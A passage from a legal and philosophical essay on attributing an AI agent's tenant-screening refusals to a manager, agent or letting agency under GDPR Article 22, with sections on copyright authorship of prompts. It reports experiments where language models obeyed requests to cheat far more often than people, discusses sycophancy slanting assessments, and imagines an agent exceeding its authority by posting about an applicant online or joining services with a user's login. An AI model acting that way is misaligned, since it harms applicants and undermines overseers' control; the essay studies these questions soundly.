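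Whether the prompter made the decision depends on what she knew about the individual when she wrote the prompt, as well as on the prompt's precision and timing. If she had considered an applicant's case and the prompt conveyed her conclusion, there is a good argument that she was meaningfully involved, even though she acted before the agent did. Helbing considers it irrelevant at which stage of a procedure the human review takes place, though he has in mind someone reviewing a machine's result.

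A manager with 200 applications will seldom read them all, because she wanted the agent to do that. She is more likely to read ten, notice what she dislikes in three of them, and write a prompt that applies to everyone. She may then have been involved in the decisions about those three, but the agent judges the other applicants by a rule she based on someone else's application.

### What people ask for when they can be vague

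People behave differently depending on how precise their instructions to a machine have to be. Köbis and colleagues tested this with a game in which participants rolled a die ten times and reported the results. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported, and they could lie. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it.

Some participants had to give the machine a rule by stating what it should report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose whether to train it on example reports that were honest, occasionally dishonest or always six. A third group set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. That share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with training data and 15% with goals. In a second experiment, 801 people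 could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar.

People who write a rule that changes a two to a six have to admit to themselves that they are cheating, while people who turn a dial towards profit do not. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* mentions earlier studies in which delegating a task made people feel less guilty about unethical results.

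The 15% figure is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, and some of the participants counted as partial cheats may have left it near the middle without much thought. The effect is probably real, since the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead and when they changed the dial's labels. But the exact gap between rules and goals depends partly on how the experiment measured each.

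Prompts in ordinary language were more like rules than like goals. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report the die rolls. By their own account, the writers asked for some cheating in 25% of the instructions, about the same as with explicit rules, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. Independent readers saw a request to cheat in 40% of the same instructions. Either the readers were too suspicious or the writers were reluctant to admit what they had asked for.

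This suggests that people become evasive because they can name a goal without saying how to reach it, not because they are typing a sentence. A prompt can state a rule or just a goal. "Refuse everyone earning under three times the rent" is a rule, while "refuse those likely to fall behind" is much closer to the dial. A letting manager who would never type "refuse foreigners" might type "choose people who will fit in" and leave the agent to work out what that means. The temptation is easy to recognise, but nobody tested this with letting managers, and the game involved only a few cents, far less than is at stake in a tenancy.

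Being vague helps the manager less in law than she might expect. A vaguer prompt makes the refusals more likely to be automated decisions, for which the agency must meet the requirements of Article 22. Vagueness does protect her opinion of herself, and perhaps her position if someone accuses her of discrimination. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding ways of delegating that make it easier for people to claim they did not know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

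These results also give supporters of the "human decision" view an argument that does not depend on payment cards. If the law treated an exact rule as the manager's own decision, agencies would have a reason to make their staff write exact rules, and people who have to write out their criteria seem to choose more honest ones. But agencies can require exact rules anyway, and an honest rule does not help the retired applicant with €300,000 in savings who was refused under it.

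### How readily models do as the prompter wants

A person who receives an instruction can judge whether to follow it. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions from the third experiment and paid them to comply. Nearly all the people and language models obeyed requests for honesty. When instructed to cheat fully, people complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time across the die game and a second game about tax, while the language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models complied more often than people even when the instructions had been written for a human.

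In the tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed 35% to the Red Cross. The models may have complied less often here because tax evasion is a familiar wrong. People asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans, intending machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%.

If the letting manager told a human assistant to find reasons to refuse single mothers, the assistant might well refuse or at least object. An agent that carries out the instruction contributes less of its own, so the outcome is more the manager's doing. The models in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current agents. The difference between how people and machines respond to such instructions may now be narrower or wider.

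The researchers also tried to prevent the cheating by adding messages to the prompts, and the effect depended on both the wording and the placement. They tested a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that inaccurate reporting of a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instruction. In the die game, these messages reduced cheating overall. The outright ban at the end of the user's instruction worked best in both games. In the tax game, the specific reminder in the system prompt made no significant difference.

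This is awkward for organisations, because the system prompt is where they would naturally put a rule for all their staff. A letting agency could write "treat every applicant fairly" in its system prompt and believe it had dealt with the problem, but on this evidence, a manager who then typed a slanted instruction might still get a slanted result. The sentence that worked best had to name the exact misconduct, which somebody must first think of, so Köbis and colleagues regard this approach as the hardest to apply widely.

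It also complicates the question of who set the criterion. The agency's system prompt and the manager's prompt may conflict, and which one the agent follows can depend on their wording and position. Reading both prompts in the records would not be enough to tell which one determined the translator's refusal.

### When a human choice looks like a machine's finding

Besides passing off a machine's decision as a person's, an agency can pass off a person's decision as a machine's. Suppose the manager meets an applicant at a viewing and dislikes her. The manager types: "I have a bad feeling about application 63. Check whether she's likely to fall behind." The agent finds that the applicant has had two employers in three years and once paid a phone bill late, and reports an elevated risk. The manager refuses her and files the report. Anyone who reads it later will see what looks like an impartial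 assessment by the system, although the manager's dislike of the applicant prompted it.

Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. In the experiments on cheating, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to dissuade. Most of its responses became refusals under each of the six combinations of message and position. The newer models resisted correction more, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised them more strongly to please users. But the experiments measured obedience to open requests to cheat, and an agent that obeys an order to misreport a die roll will not necessarily slant its assessment of a tenant because the manager mentioned a bad feeling.

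The letting prompt also has a simpler flaw that doesn't depend on sycophancy. The manager asked the agent to look for signs of trouble in only one of the 200 files. Most people have changed jobs or paid a bill late, so a search for bad signs will usually find some. The comparison would therefore be unfair even if every statement in the report were true.

Memory can make this worse. The AEPD warns that agents may create personalised bubbles by reflecting and amplifying their users' preferences, and that this feedback can influence the people who are supposed to supervise the agents. If the agent's memory includes the manager's tendency to refuse people who change jobs often, it may start presenting frequent job changes as a risk without being prompted. She then sees her own preference confirmed by what looks like an independent source. The European Commission worried in 1992 that officials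 would defer to a computer's result because it seemed objective, and here the manager would be deferring to a result that reflects her own preference.

An agency could test for this by running application 63 again exactly as it was, but with the manager's sentence replaced by a neutral one, such as "assess the risk of arrears". It could also try "I liked the woman in application 63". The AEPD recommends keeping the inputs, intermediate steps and settings of a decision so that the controller can repeat it. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, one repetition would prove little. But if the agent reported an elevated risk in 18 of 20 runs that mentioned the manager's bad feeling and in four of 20 with the neutral wording, the hint accounted for most of the elevated-risk findings.

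Such a result would give the agency reason to offer two accounts that cannot both be true. To avoid Article 22, it would want to argue that the manager had decided. To answer an accusation of prejudice, it would prefer to say that the system had assessed the applicant neutrally. Which account is right depends largely on what the manager would have done if the agent had reported a low risk. If she would have refused the applicant anyway, the decision was hers and the report made no difference. If she would have offered the applicant the flat, the agent's finding affected the decision, but the manager's hint had helped to produce that finding.

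## Tests for saying whose decision it was

An attribution test is a rule for saying whose decision an outcome was. Asking what the manager would have done if the agent had reported a low risk is an informal test of this kind. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several such tests, mostly for other situations in which people act through machines or each other. The tests can give different answers about the same refusal, partly because people have different reasons for asking who decided. A regulator applying Article 22 wants to know whether a person took part in the decision about this applicant. A judge may need to know who has to compensate her, and her friends will want to know whose fault it was.

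The freelance translator, whose recent income was well below her average for the year, is a useful case for these tests. The agent refused her, and nobody at the letting agency had opened her file.

### Individual consideration

On the strictest view, a human made the decision only if a human weighed the particular person's case. Thomas Helbing's conditions for Article 22 come close to this view. Nobody weighed the translator's case, so by this test no human decided to refuse her.

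Critics of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets after launch without further human involvement, have proposed a similar test. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a disagreement about it. Peter Asaro and others insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roorda thinks commanders can keep enough control without such a decision if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. The letting manager resembles Roorda's commander, because she did all her thinking in advance.

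The best argument for the individual consideration test is the case of the retired applicant whom the income rule excluded despite his savings. The test protects each applicant's chance to have a person review their case who might notice something unusual, and this is a large part of Article 22's purpose.

But suppose the manager types "refuse everyone with a foreign surname" and opens no files. She has not considered any individual case, so under this test no human refused these applicants. That may be the right answer under Article 22, but it is the wrong answer to the question of who discriminated, because the manager chose the group to exclude and the agent only found its members.

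For regulators, too, it is not enough that the reviewer considered the case. The reviewer must also have been able to change the outcome.

### Difference-making

To find out what affected an outcome, one changes a single factor, holds everything else fixed and sees whether the outcome changes. An agency can do this much more easily with an AI agent than with a person, because it can run the same applications through the agent again.

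Suppose the manager's prompt was "refuse everyone earning under three times the rent", a threshold of €2,700 a month. She didn't specify a period, and the agent used income from the last three months. It refused 80 of the 200 applicants. The letting agency now tries a more generous prompt, "under twice the rent", which lowers the threshold to €1,800. It also tries a different agent, which uses income from the last twelve months. The 80 refused applicants fall into five groups.

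| Example of monthly income (last 3 months / last 12 months) | New prompt, same agent | Same prompt, new agent | New prompt and new agent | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 / €2,000 | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | 30 |
| €1,500 / €3,000 | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | 10 |
| €2,100 / €3,100 (the translator) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | 20 |
| €1,500 / €2,200 | Refused | Refused | Accepted | 5 |
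| €1,400 / €1,400 | Refused | Refused | Refused | 15 |

The prompt made the difference for the 30 people with steady but modest incomes, and the agent made it for the 10 who had a bad three months after a good year. For the translator and 19 others, both made the difference, because changing either one would have changed the outcome.

These results don't divide responsibility into shares. Changing only the prompt rescues 50 people and changing only the agent rescues 30, but changing both rescues 65, not 80. Nothing about the translator's case makes an equal split between the manager and the agent the right way to divide responsibility for her refusal. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys, it is more natural to say that each of them opened it than that each opened half of it.

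The test is harder to apply to the five people with €1,500 and €2,200. Changing only the prompt or only the agent's choice of period would not have helped them, so a simple version of the test implies that neither made a difference and that nobody refused them. But each was enough to exclude them. Philosophers usually fix this by asking whether a factor would have mattered if something else had also been different. Under the more generous prompt, the agent's choice of period does determine whether these five get the flat, so both factors count under the revised test.

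A more serious problem is that the answer depends on which alternative is used for comparison. If the agency had tried "two and a half times the rent", or €2,250, the translator would still have failed with €2,100, and the manager's prompt would seem to have made no difference to her. If the agency had compared the prompt with no prompt at all, the manager would have made the difference in all 80 cases, because an agent without a task refuses nobody. An agency could probably find a comparison that produced the answer it wanted. The fairest alternative is a prompt that a sensible manager might otherwise have typed, but people will disagree about what that is.

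This test works best when it is obvious which alternative to compare against. For the manager's bad feeling about application 63, the natural comparison is the same request without the bad feeling. The test is much worse for identifying a decision-maker, because it also counts people who had no idea they were affecting anyone. A developer who set the agent's default period to three months would have made the difference to the translator without ever having heard of the letting agency.

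### Meaningful human control

A typing error in a prompt can change who gets a flat just as a good reason can, so both pass the difference-making test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a stricter test, which they call meaningful human control. It builds on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who held that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to processes that include machines. Unlike the meaningful human involvement that regulators look for under Article 22, meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to look at the individual case.

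They set two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. Most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

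An agent that screens tenants could fail in the same way. The manager's reason for refusing someone is that they won't pay the rent. Suppose the agent relies instead on the spelling in the covering letters, and the bad spellers in its first few batches happen to have poor payment records. Its refusals would look sensible. To check, the letting agency could give it an application with terrible spelling and ten years of punctual payments. If the agent refused that applicant, it was not responding to the manager's reason.

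The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or used the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

These conditions explain why a person's presence isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". That description would also fit an assistant who approves a refusal every two seconds. They agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without acting near the event in time or space. But they doubt that following today's procedures is enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons well or feel responsible for what they do.

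The conditions also work better for the case of the foreign surnames. A system can be under meaningful human control and still be used for a bad goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because the weapon offers a military advantage. They consider this commander in control and clearly culpable. The letting manager who types "refuse everyone with a foreign surname" is in control in the same sense, because the agent responds to her reason and she understands what it will do.

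An agency can't meet Article 22 by proving it has its agent under control. Suppose a manager spends a month trying out the agent, learns how it treats irregular incomes, and finds that it responds well to evidence about whether people will pay. She then lets it refuse applicants without opening their files. Both conditions could be met, but the applicants still get no human consideration, and the refusals would almost certainly be automated decisions under Article 22. This isn't really a flaw in the theory, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presented their conditions as necessary for control and did not write them for data-protection law.

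The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system must respond to. They could be the manager's, the supplier's or those of the legislators who wrote the rules on letting. If the manager wants any tenant who will pay and the company wants only tenants who will stay for five years, an agent could satisfy one but not the other.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

The tracing condition can fail for everyone involved. In a 2004 article on machines that learn, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem the responsibility gap. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine can predict everything it will do, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not predict or control. Nobody can then take responsibility, because the machine can't either.

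A gap can also arise from ordinary misunderstandings. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the letting case, the supplier might know that its agent often misreads freelancers' invoices, but assume that customers check refusals before sending them. The manager might accept responsibility for the refusals but believe that the agent reads invoices perfectly, so neither would have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

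One reply is that people can be responsible for relying on something unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot blame the coin for the result. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about legal negligence. The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it comes about, so an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. The manager could not have known that the agent would refuse the translator, but anyone who delegates 200 tenancy decisions to a language model can foresee that it will treat some applicants wrongly.

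This reply works less well for a manager who doesn't know how unreliable the agent is. Someone who tosses a coin knows she is leaving the result to chance. But if the supplier assured the manager that the agent was excellent with freelancers, and she had no way to check, she didn't knowingly gamble with the translator's application.

In that case, someone may be responsible for an earlier act or omission. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to pilots, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, or have someone else check. If a pilot couldn't have discovered a fault, those who designed or maintained the aircraft may be responsible instead. Likewise, the letting agency should have tested the agent on a few freelancers before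 using it, and the supplier should have made that possible.

Together these replies make the gap much smaller than Matthias feared, but they don't close it. If the supplier, the agency and the manager all take reasonable care, and the agent still does something none of them had reason to expect, it may be nobody's fault. The same is true of some accidents that involve no AI, and the law can still require somebody to put things right.

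### Authority

When a landlord authorises an estate agent to sign a lease, the lease binds the landlord, even if he has never met the tenant. The basic rule of agency law is that what one person does within the authority given by another counts as the other's act. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense, but one could still apply the idea to prompts. Whatever the AI agent does within the scope of an instruction would then count as the act of whoever gave the instruction.

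The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar approach. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national legislation, so it has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree in advance who an automated system's actions will be attributed to. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this.

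The official guide to the model law explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person doesn't have to know about the individual steps the system took. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about what the person intended or knew, but left this to judges. It also left ordinary agency law in place, so if the manager uses the AI agent for the letting agency's business, the resulting contracts would normally be the letting agency's, not hers.

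An unexpected action can still have different consequences from an expected one. Suppose the agent offers someone the €900 flat for €9 a month. Under Article 7, this is still the letting agency's offer. But Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, would prevent the applicant from relying on the offer if the agency could not reasonably have expected the mistake and the applicant should have realised the price was wrong.

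The authority test works best with vague prompts. A manager who types "Deal with the applications" gives the agent very wide authority, so nearly any decision it makes about them counts as hers. She can't reduce her responsibility by saying less. This removes one of the attractions Köbis and colleagues found in vague goals, which is that people can profit from cheating without having to ask for it.

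However, Article 7 cannot distinguish human decisions from automated ones. According to UNCITRAL's guide, its purpose is to link an output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself", so the answer is always a person. If that also determined who made the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would never apply. Bygrave raised the same objection to the argument about programmers.

It is also unclear whose decision it is when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose the agent refuses the translator, then posts a warning about her on a landlords' forum without the manager's authority. UNCITRAL's rule doesn't clearly settle the matter. The manager wasn't using the agent "for that purpose", but her not expecting the post doesn't by itself make it somebody else's act. Blycha and colleagues list acts outside an agent's authority among the questions the law still resolves slowly and after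 the event, if at all.

Businesses that trade with each other can deal with some of this in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for this purpose, prepared for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it. The translator, however, has no contract with the letting agency and never had the chance to agree to such terms.

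### Organisational responsibility

The law could hold an organisation responsible for the actions of any agent it deploys, whoever "decided". The letting agency would then clearly be responsible for the post on the landlords' forum, because it deployed the agent and gave it internet access.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Similarly, under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law, a party that breaks a legal rule doesn't normally escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system.

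Madeleine Clare Elish gave one of the strongest reasons for looking at the organisation first in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She warned that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that human operators can similarly protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. People blamed the operators and pilots, although the design of the systems had contributed to their confusion.

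The letting assistant could easily end up in this position. If a refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the agency can produce a record showing that she approved it. The difference-making test would support the agency, since she could have stopped the email and didn't. If the law rewards organisations for having a human in the process, they have a reason to put someone there even if that person can do nothing useful.

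Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. According to the philosopher Kamm, the captain is responsible, not Jim, because the captain created the dilemma. The assistant's situation is far less terrible, but somebody else created it too. If the letting agency gives her hundreds of refusals to approve and two seconds for each, the agency is mainly responsible for the bad approvals.

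Elish's warning doesn't excuse everyone who works close to a machine. The manager who asked for people with foreign surnames to be refused knew what she was asking for and could have asked for something else. Calling her a crumple zone would let her shift the blame to a system that did what she wanted. Personal blame depends on what the person knew and could do, so the tracing condition is a better guide to it than closeness to the machine.

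This difference does not affect the organisation's responsibility. The letting agency is responsible for the manager's prejudice and the assistant's haste in the same way, although it should probably discipline the manager and give the assistant more time. The organisation's responsibility also does not show whether Article 22 applies, because an organisation is responsible for its employees' decisions as well as its software's.

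This test also becomes harder to apply when several organisations are involved. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act places separate duties on the provider of an AI system and on its deployer, and that the company supplying the underlying model may be a third party with its own duties. In the American case *Mobley v Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues also cite, a court allowed a claim that a company selling screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The credit-scoring ruling likewise treated a score as the supplier's decision where a lender draws strongly on it. The organisation that deploys an agent may therefore be only one of those responsible.

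### Where the five tests disagree

The table applies the tests to four ways of refusing an applicant.

| Test | The manager reads application 17 and tells the agent to refuse it | "Refuse everyone with a foreign surname", with no files opened | "Refuse those likely to fall behind", with no files opened | The same prompt, but an assistant approves each refusal unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consideration | Manager | No human | No human | No human |
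| Difference-making | Manager | Manager | Manager and agent, depending on the comparison | Manager, agent and assistant |
| Meaningful human control | Manager | Manager | Manager, if she understands the agent and it responds to her reasons; otherwise perhaps nobody | The same, as the assistant's click adds nothing |
| Authority | Manager, acting for the letting agency | Manager, acting for the letting agency | Manager, acting for the letting agency | Manager, acting for the letting agency |
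| Organisational responsibility | Letting agency | Letting agency | Letting agency | Letting agency |

When the manager has read the file and chosen the applicant, she has clearly made the decision, and the letting agency is responsible for it because she works there.

In the case of the foreign surnames, individual consideration is the only test under which no human decided. This doesn't show that the test is mistaken, because it concerns what the applicants received, not what the manager did. The manager is still to blame, even though no human judged their applications.

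The tests' results differ most for the ordinary prompt about arrears. The refusal is entirely the manager's act under the authority test, but no human made it under the individual consideration test. Both can be true in the translator's case, because the agent can act on the manager's instructions without the manager considering the translator individually. The meaningful human control test gives no fixed answer, because it depends on facts that the prompt doesn't reveal, such as whether the manager knew that the agent counted only three months of income.

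Adding the assistant changes the answer only under the difference-making test, and in the way Elish warned about. The assistant then counts as one of the people who decided, although she contributed only a chance to stop the email, which she had no time to use.

For Article 22, the most suitable rule combines individual consideration with a requirement that the person could have changed the outcome. Authority and organisational responsibility don't work here because they always point to a person or an organisation, but they are much better for finding someone who has to answer to the translator. Meaningful human control is the best guide to whether the manager herself deserves blame.

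The purpose determines which test applies, so the letting agency can't pick whichever test suits it. If the translator asks for a human to reconsider her application, it matters whether anyone considered it before, so it doesn't help the agency to reply that the manager acted within her authority.

### Who is the author of a prompted picture?

Copyright lawyers have been arguing about a similar question, whether writing a prompt makes someone the author of the picture an AI produces. The answer matters because under American law, a work must have a human author to get copyright.

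The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output to count as its author. To illustrate this, the Office prompted an AI system for a picture of a cat with glasses, wearing a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system produced the cat but left out some details in the prompt, such as the highly detailed wood. It also had to choose the cat's breed, size and pose, which the prompt didn't specify, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture.

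Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the system determines how to express them. The instruction "Refuse those likely to fall behind" is like the request for a cat, because the manager had the idea of excluding risky tenants and the agent determined what counted as a risk and which people posed one.

The Office relied on older cases in which one person gave another instructions. In one, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, but a court held that this did not make the charity a joint author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a collection of maps. He was the author because the printer did not change the substance of his work. The manager who says "refuse application 17" resembles the man with the maps, while the one who asks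 for risky tenants to be refused is closer to the charity.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, revising a prompt many times does not make the user the author of the output, because the user is only "re-rolling" the dice. Choosing the best result does not make the user the author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared this to walking into a gallery in search of a painting of an elephant at sunset. A visitor who finds one hasn't painted it. Rubber-stamp review has the same problem, because somebody accepts a finished refusal and then calls it their own decision.

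Several critics think the US Copyright Office underestimates prompts. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag had told the Office that someone who gives sufficiently detailed instructions should count as the author if the output reflects their original conception. Gans agreed with them in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*. In *Prompting Progress*, Lee criticised the Office's earlier 2023 guidance and argued that neither the Constitution nor the Copyright Act requires authors to control or predict the result as the Office demanded. Cire (2025), in *Holes in U.S. Copyright Office’s Guidance for AI-Assisted Works*, objected that computer randomness differs from what people usually mean by randomness, and that users can have more control than the Office recognised.

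This last objection has some merit. The Office itself notes that users of the image generator Midjourney can fix a number called a seed, after which the same prompt produces nearly identical pictures. But a user can get the same result every time without having chosen it. If the letting agent refused the translator in every one of twenty runs, its behaviour would be predictable, but the manager would still not have chosen to count three months of income. The Office also treats control as more important than predictability.

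Courts have not yet settled the matter. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's case, which left in place a ruling against copyright for a picture made by his "Creativity Machine" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). But Thaler had named the machine as the author and described the picture as its autonomous work, so the case didn't establish how much a person who writes prompts must contribute to count as the author.

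A better test is the case of Jason Allen, who used more than 600 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* describes his argument that using AI is no different from using a camera, which the Supreme Court accepted as a tool of authorship in the nineteenth century. Allen's case was still before the court in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, noted in March that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office had set a clear minimum for the human contribution. The Office may also change its view, as it has left open the possibility that future systems will give users enough control. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* (2025) predicted that the Office would accept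 more works made partly with AI as the tools improve.

### Why blame may need a different threshold

Avery Williams of the law firm McKool Smith warned that the Office's policy could leave hundreds of millions of images "essentially authorless". That would disappoint the people who made the images, but everyone else could use them freely. If nobody were responsible for the translator's refusal, however, she would bear all the harm, although she had no part in choosing the system. The law can therefore set a stricter test for who gets a copyright than for who is responsible for harm.

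Authorship and blame also depend on different things. Someone who pays a criminal to burn down a warehouse may let him choose the night, the fuel and the way in. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, she contributed only an idea, but nobody would acquit her of arson for that reason. Wanting the building to burn and hiring someone to burn it is enough to make her guilty. Likewise, the manager who asked the agent to refuse people with foreign surnames can't defend herself by pointing out that the agent found the names.

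Blame can also have the higher threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. If the manager had good reason to trust the agent and gave it a reasonable prompt, she might deserve no blame for the translator's refusal, even though the letting agency still had to correct it. A person who accidentally determined every detail of a harmful result might not deserve blame either.

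Article 22 is closer to copyright because both depend on who settled the particulars. An artist who wants a copyright and a letting agency that wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions would both argue that a prompt counts for a great deal. If the translator alleged discrimination, the agency would instead argue that the prompt counts for little. With separate thresholds, it could lose both arguments. The manager's prompt may contain too little judgement about the translator to make the refusal a human decision, but enough to make the agency answer for it.

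## Who must answer to the affected person, and with what records

As the controller, the letting agency has to answer to the translator under the GDPR whether or not its refusal of her application was an automated decision. If the refusal was automated, the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and owes her the safeguards that go with it. If a person made the decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the agency must still treat her fairly, use accurate data about her and give her a copy of that data if she asks. If the agency confused her with somebody of the same name who owed rent, it would break the GDPR's accuracy rule even if the manager made the mistake without using any software.

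The argument over who decided therefore affects what the translator can demand much more than whom she can demand it from.

### Why an agent's autonomy is no defence

Two data-protection authorities applied this to AI agents in early 2026. The British authority, the ICO, published a report in January, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), and the Spanish authority issued guidance in February. The ICO expected some organisations to blame their agents for errors, but said that agents are not legal entities and that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". It accepted that nobody who deploys an agent fully controls its behaviour. But the organisation still decides whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

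The AEPD reached the same result by treating an agent as one of the means that a controller chooses. A letting agency that picks an unpredictable tool is therefore responsible for what the tool does.

Neither text binds a court. The ICO presented its report as early thoughts and is still developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The AEPD called its guidance an introductory study. But their shared conclusion is unlikely to change, because it follows from the GDPR's definition of a controller and not from anything particular to agents.

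Both authorities also warned against passing the burden down to individuals. The AEPD lists this among the threats that agents bring. It wrote that when something fails, organisations are tempted to blame the human supervisor instead of the wider faults that made the failure possible. It wants users and supervisors to have clear, limited responsibilities, and it does not accept either role as a substitute for the controller's care in designing the process and choosing the agent. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes the same danger.

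The ICO was more concerned about end users, especially members of the public. They are unlikely to know how to set rules for an agent or fix it when it goes wrong, particularly if it works faster than they can follow. The ICO therefore thought it unsuitable to leave governance to them alone, and it expects suppliers to make sure a system suits their customers and the customers' tasks before selling it.

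Suppose the letting agency's staff handbook says that whoever approves a refusal is responsible for making sure it is correct. The agency might be able to discipline the assistant under that rule, but the rule does not release the agency from answering to the translator.

### The manager who prompts, within her instructions and beyond them

When a manager follows the letting agency's instructions for using the agent, she acts under the agency's authority and is not a separate controller. The translator's claim under the GDPR is therefore against the agency.

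This usually remains true when she breaks the agency's rules. If the agency has forbidden staff to consider nationality and the manager tells the agent to refuse foreign applicants anyway, she is still choosing tenants for the agency. In December 2023, in a case about the German landlord Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that a company can be fined for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management did not know about them. In April 2024, it ruled on a lawyer's claim against juris, a legal database operator that had kept sending him advertising after he objected. The Court held that a controller cannot escape a claim for compensation merely by arguing that someone under its authority failed to follow instructions.

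If the manager instead uses the agent for her own purposes rather than the agency's, the European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors treat her as a controller in her own right. She might, for example, ask it to work out where a former boyfriend lives from his old application for a flat. The agency may still have to explain why its agent let her search old applications, because it has a duty to keep them secure.

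Many real cases will be less clear than these. The ICO warns that employees who experiment with agents may quickly end up using personal data in ways nobody anticipated, and that agents created for one task and then deleted are especially hard to oversee. Suppose the manager is behind with her work and pastes forty applications into an assistant on her personal account. She has exceeded her instructions, but for the agency's purposes, so the agency very probably remains the controller. But it has no contract with the assistant's supplier, and perhaps no record of what she entered. If the agency had urged its staff to try AI tools, it would also struggle to show that she had exceeded her instructions.

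The agent can also go beyond its instructions. The AEPD points out that an agent working with a user's login details might accept terms or consent to data use on the user's behalf, and so create a relationship with a company the user has never heard of. An AI agent handling a letting would do this if it signed up to a tenant-checking website and uploaded the translator's payslips. The AEPD expects the controller to prevent this, for instance by listing in advance the services the agent may use.

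### When the supplier is more than a processor

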